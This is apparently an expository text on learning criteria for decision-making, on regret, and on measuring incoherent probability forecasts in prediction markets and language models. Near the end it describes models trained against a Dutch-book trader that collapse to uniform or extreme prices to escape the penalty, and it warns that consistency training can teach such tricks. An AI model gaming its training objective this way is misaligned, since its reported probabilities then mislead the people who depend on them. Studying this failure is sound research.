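For example, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Two agents can cooperate on 90% of days and estimate their payoff at 0.5. On each remaining day, one player tests hypotheses while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 1 then yields only 0.2 per test, so the agents can reject it forever.

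The players coordinate their tests in this proof, so it doesn't show that two agents built separately would learn to cooperate. It also shows a weakness in the criterion, since the agents can reject the hypothesis "cooperate, for a reward of 0.6" too, even though it would be right on most days. They can do so because they test it only on days when the other player defects.

### Expected utility and regret

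If every option is a lottery whose average payoff is easy to calculate, the agent learns to choose the one with the highest average, as an expected utility maximiser would, but without needing a probability for every outcome of every action. The criterion takes the rewards as given, however, so it doesn't address the dispute over money pumps.

Researchers who study repeated choices more often measure an agent's regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best alternative would have earned. An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret shrinks to zero. No deterministic agent can achieve this with options A and B above. If it takes A, it gets 0.5 when B would have given it 1, and if it takes B, it gets nothing when A would have given it 0.5. Known algorithms can shrink average regret to zero if they can choose at random and the environment can't predict the result.

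Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. In their example, the agent takes the first of two options with probability p. The first option gives a reward of 0.25 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more.

| Probability of taking the first option | First option pays | Second option pays | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
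| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Always taking the first option earns three times as much as always taking the second, but only the second policy has no regret. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people whom it expects to leave some money behind. Philosophers disagree about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem, so the example won't persuade everyone. It also requires payoffs that depend on the agent's probabilities. When payoffs don't depend on how the agent chooses, low regret means that the agent has done nearly as well as the best alternative.

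Oesterheld and colleagues accept that computers can nearly always randomise in a way that no adversary could predict, but they object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on this.

### Slow learning and irreversible mistakes

The criterion restricts only behavior in the limit, so an agent can't use it to decide how to bet on a single mathematical conjecture. The auction can also be extremely slow. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the 5-dollar bill and promises 0.5, the tenth recommends the 10-dollar bill and promises 1, and no others bid. The tenth can't win until it has saved more than 0.5, which takes over 10²² days with the allowances above. Allowances of 1/(√n × i²) would cut this to about 800 days, but the bound on total overestimation over a million days would rise from 24 to about 3,300, or 0.0033 per day.

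Testing can harm the agent even without random exploration. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for a harmful action, the agent has to keep taking that action or raise its own estimate to match. The tests can become rarer over time, but a single test may do permanent damage. Suppose pressing a button makes every later reward zero. An agent that presses it once and then learns to estimate zero still satisfies both requirements, because the criterion doesn't compare the agent's rewards with those it could have received by not pressing the button.

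The guarantees also depend on the class of hypotheses. If no hypothesis in the class recommends a good option, the criterion doesn't require the agent to try it. The criterion also doesn't require estimates for related options to be consistent with each other, whereas a logical inductor's prices eventually are. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could require this consistency.

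### Plans with several steps

An agent that cares about later rewards could auction the right to act and to collect whatever follows. But this makes it harder to credit the right bidder. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss the next day and pays 15 dollars on heads or 5 on tails the day after, for an average of 10. A bidder buys the right to this payoff for 10 dollars and must sell it to anyone who offers more. After heads, a newcomer buys it for slightly over 10. After tails, nobody does, and the first bidder collects 5. The first bidder therefore gets back only about 7.50 on average. Bidding 7.50 also loses money, because the newcomer can then buy at just over 7.50. The first bidder breaks even only by bidding 5, so the agent may choose an action worth 6 instead.

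If owners could refuse to sell, a rich bidder could buy a long series of actions cheaply and keep better bidders out. Competition among newcomers is a more promising remedy. If two newcomers both know that the coin landed heads, they will bid the price up to nearly 15, and the first bidder can again afford to pay about 10.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes a market of this kind. At each step, the highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, collects any immediate reward and then receives the next winner's bid. In equilibrium, each bid equals the total reward the bidder can expect from that point on. The paper suggests charging owners a small rent to stop them from holding out. The design descends from John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine", older learning systems in which simple programs bid for the right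 to act. This equilibrium result doesn't limit how much the agent can lose before the bids become accurate.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) bounds the reward lost when bids are inaccurate. Suppose every bid is within β of the bidder's true value, meaning the total reward that would follow if that bidder acted now and the best available bidder acted at every later step. The highest bid wins, and since the best bidder can underbid by at most β and the winner can overbid by at most β, the winner's value is within 2β of the best. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, the total loss is at most 2β(1 + γ + γ² + …). With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2. The theorem assumes that bids are accurate to within β, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues' auction uses tests to drive out bidders that promise too much, but only for choices whose rewards arrive immediately.

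## Incoherence measured in actual forecasters

We can test a forecaster for incoherence before we know whether its forecasts come true. The test requires only the forecaster's prices for some related statements and a list of the logically possible worlds. A computer then searches for a book of bets that makes a profit in all of those worlds. Researchers have run such tests on prediction markets, where traders can keep the profit, and on language models, where the profit only measures how inconsistent the answers are.

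### Arbitrage on a prediction market

Polymarket is an online exchange for shares in events such as elections and football matches. Each outcome has a "yes" share that pays if it occurs and a "no" share that pays if it doesn't. If exactly one of several outcomes must occur, the prices of their "yes" shares should sum to 1. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. For 7,051 of the 17,218 outcomes they studied, even the outcome's own "yes" and "no" prices summed to noticeably less than 1 at some point.

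Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only 291,424 dollars for the same twelve months. The two estimates measure different things. Saguillo and colleagues grouped all of a trader's purchases within about half an hour and accepted sets that lacked unlikely outcomes, so some of these traders may have been gambling. Gebele and colleagues required a complete set of shares bought within ten minutes, or a conversion of shares the trader had acquired at most about ten seconds earlier. They also left out mismatches between "yes" and "no" on a single outcome, because Polymarket runs both from one list of offers. In a week of records they found only 20 such discrepancies, which looked like faults in the data feed.

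Suppose A, B and C are the only candidates in an election. A "no" share on A and a "no" share on B together pay 1 dollar if A or B wins and 2 dollars if C wins, the same as holding a dollar and a "yes" share on C. Polymarket lets traders convert the two "no" shares into the dollar and the "yes" share immediately, but not the reverse. A trader who buys all three "yes" shares for 97 cents therefore has to wait for the result to collect the dollar, and could probably earn more elsewhere if the election is years away.

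In price records from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of mispricing in the direction that has no conversion and 36 in the direction that has one. So a price-setter can stay incoherent for some time because traders have better uses for their money.

Traders also have to notice which markets are logically connected. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections. The model flagged 1,576 pairs as dependent. After further checks by program and by hand, only 13 met their definition of a pair open to arbitrage.

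### Ten checks on language models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, all of which now have successors. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles and concerned events after the models' training data ended. For each question, the researchers generated logically related ones and asked the models to forecast each one separately.

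The score for a group of forecasts is based on an imaginary market maker that lets a trader move each price from the forecast p to a new value p′. The trader gains ln p′ − ln p if the statement is true and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. The score is the largest total gain the trader can guarantee. If a model gives "rain" a probability of 0.5 and "no rain" 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains 0.01 whether or not it rains. A group fails the check if its score is 0.01 or more.

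This score penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than the guaranteed profit per share does. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, so the profit per share is still 0.05. But the score rises from 0.01 to 0.057, because a price of 0.89 for "rain" implies 0.11 for "no rain", which is eleven times the quoted price.

The table gives four of the ten checks. A positive correlation means that forecasters with worse consistency scores also tended to have worse Brier scores. The first figure in each pair is for prediction-market questions and the second is for questions from news articles.

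| Check | What coherence requires | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A statement and its negation sum to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a statement have the same price | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | A statement costs no more than anything it implies | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conditional | The price of P times the price of Q given P equals the price of "P and Q" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
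| All ten combined | | | 0.62, 0.49 |

Consistency on conditional probabilities thus predicted accuracy well, but consistency on negation predicted it poorly for the news questions. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined consistency score therefore predicted accuracy only a little better than MMLU did, although MMLU doesn't test forecasting.

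They also tried to repair the forecasts with a program that asked GPT-4o mini a question and some related ones, calculated the consistent prices the trader would move the answers to, and returned the new price for the original question. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the repair, especially after several rounds, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

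This is consistent with the theorem that moving incoherent prices to the nearest coherent ones always improves the total Brier score, because the theorem concerns the whole group of prices and the program returned only one of them. Suppose a model's prices for "rain" and "no rain" are both 0.6, and we correct both to 0.5. On a dry day the score for "rain" improves from 0.36 to 0.25, but the score for "no rain" worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, so someone who asked only about "no rain" gets a worse forecast.

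### Searching for the best Dutch book

A list of checks can miss inconsistencies that involve many statements at once. Andrews and Sarkar instead calculated the largest guaranteed profit per share from any book on a whole set of statements. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked about the next day's return, for 100 stock-date pairs. They measured returns in units of the stock's usual daily variation and divided them into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges form 14 combinations that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model priced each one in a separate session.

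In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to only 0.7833. With these probabilities as prices, a trader can buy a third of a share in each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a share in the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 0.0111.

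Correcting this incoherence would hardly affect accuracy. Moving to the nearest coherent prices, 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, improves the total Brier score by 0.0004 in every world.

The study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models across all its experiments. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002067 per share for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. The others were GPT-OSS-20B, three versions of GPT-5.6, five Claude models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5), Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3-235B. None of the studies described here tested later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

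The models ranked in a similar order on coherence and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the most incoherent model was about a hundred times as incoherent as the least, while average Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Some of the newer models may have seen the actual returns during training, which could have improved their Brier scores.

Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes incoherence worse. Adding questions about the returns of two stocks together raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the original profit. Larger sets of statements give a trader more books to choose from, so they also compared sets of equal size. In some sets, the probabilities of the joint events had to add up to the probability of a single event, while in others the same number of joint events had looser connections. The tighter connections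 raised the profit by 0.00097 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days.

The model also became less coherent when the request included an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. Incoherence rose most, to about ten times its original level, when the user expressed optimism or offered a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A gut feeling might justify changing a forecast, but not making forecasts inconsistent with one another.

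Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. The test also works before anyone can know the outcome. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080.

### Different conversations, different prices

Asking GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one request almost eliminated its incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. It used three kinds of test, each on ten forecasting questions about politics, economics and other current affairs. The table shows examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered each question in a separate chat.

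| Test | Prices | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|
| Extensionality: two wordings of one event have the same price | 0.03 that conflict between India and Pakistan will cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027; 0.10 that the death toll will reach four figures | 0.07 |
| Monotonicity: a narrower event costs no more than a wider one | 0.60 that Russia will control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026; 0.80 that it will control at least 75% | At least 0.20 |
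| Normalization: an event and its opposite sum to 1 | 0.35 that China will blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026; 0.88 that it won't | 0.23 |

In the Donbass example, a trader buys the 70% share for 60 cents and sells the 75% share for 80 cents, gaining 20 cents. If Russia controls at least 75%, the two payouts cancel, and if it controls less than 70%, neither share pays. In between, the trader collects an extra dollar.

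With separate chats, the models violated almost every test on more than half of the questions. Within a single chat, Gemini failed only three of its 30 tests and Gemma one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep the same beliefs from one chat to the next. They count even the smallest violations as failures, so we can't compare their failure rates directly with those of Paleka and colleagues.

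Whether such a model is coherent thus depends on which answers we count as its prices. Coherence within a single chat doesn't protect the model from a trader, who can open as many chats as necessary. The single-chat results do show that a person who needs several related forecasts should ask for them together.

Dragonevskiy argues in a preprint that language models' prices depend on context because their initial training rewards them for predicting the next piece of text. Suppose half the training text is by an author who always asserts φ, and half is by one who always denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The best possible predictor of this text gives φ a probability of 0.8 after a formal opening and 0.2 after an informal one. A trader can sell a $1 bet on φ in a formal conversation, buy the same bet in an informal one, and keep 60 cents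 whether or not φ is true.

The style of a question is evidence about who is writing, so using it to predict text is not a mistake. But it isn't evidence about whether φ is true, so the number is faulty when read as a belief about φ. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because training never compares the probabilities given to the same statement in two contexts.

The theorem shows how such prices could arise from perfect training on an artificial collection of texts. It doesn't establish that real chatbots are inconsistent for the same reason, especially since they also go through further training.

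### Training a model against a trader

Dragonevskiy first measured the incoherence of SmolLM3-3B and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The median guaranteed profit within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model, which met the planned condition for abandoning the project. A later analysis found larger inconsistencies between formats. By comparing answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian with answers to true-or-false questions in English, the trader made an average profit of 0.151 against the smallest Qwen model, 0.021 against the middle one and 0.064 against the largest.

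The training experiments therefore continued with Dutch books on statements and their negations and on the same statement in two formats. Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit of the best available trader. Over four runs, the median profit from negations averaged 0.003, compared with 0.331 without the trader. But half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. The model could avoid the penalty by pricing everything at 0.5, or by giving extreme prices that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

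Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccuracy, based on the Brier score for statements whose truth was known. The table gives average results over ten runs of each kind.

| Training | Profit from negations | Profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The accuracy penalty alone explains part of the improvement on negations, but only the trader reduced inconsistency between formats. The full method answered 84.8% of factual questions correctly and training on facts alone answered 83.2%, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability.

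The trader in these experiments was told in advance which books were genuine. In another version, the trader was a small neural network that had to learn this by trial and error, choosing among four genuine books and four decoys that relied on false logical relations. It split its budget about equally between the two kinds at first and ended with 75% on the genuine books. The language model trained against it became about as coherent as the one trained against the fully informed trader.

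The method was less reliable with the 7-billion-parameter model. One of four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the standard for stability, although four later runs with different settings didn't collapse. The training and test statements came from the same families of templates, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to ordinary conversation.

### Coherent answers that are badly wrong

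A forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, and no choice of related questions would reveal its error. A trader who uses only logic also couldn't profit by betting against the consistent flat-earther in Dragonevskiy's example.

An incoherent forecaster can also pass a narrow test. One that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, which would require it to give "P and Q" a probability of 0.25. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to score well on consistency might learn such tricks instead of becoming a better forecaster. They suggest having an opponent choose the checks that the model is most likely to fail.

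Qwen2.5-7B's nearly perfect coherence within a single format was partly an illusion of this kind. Dragonevskiy measured the model's confidence on a scale from 0 for a price of 0.5 to 1 for a price of 0 or 1, and a price of 0.99 scores about 0.92. The model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. A model that prices nearly everything at 0 or 1 can pass many consistency checks, however inaccurate its prices are. In the preprint, Dragonevskiy calls this problem confident degeneration.

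The larger Qwen models may therefore be less incoherent because they are more overconfident rather than better at reasoning. SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real facts than about invented ones, as a well-informed forecaster should be, so the Qwen models' overconfidence may come from how developers trained them and not from size alone.
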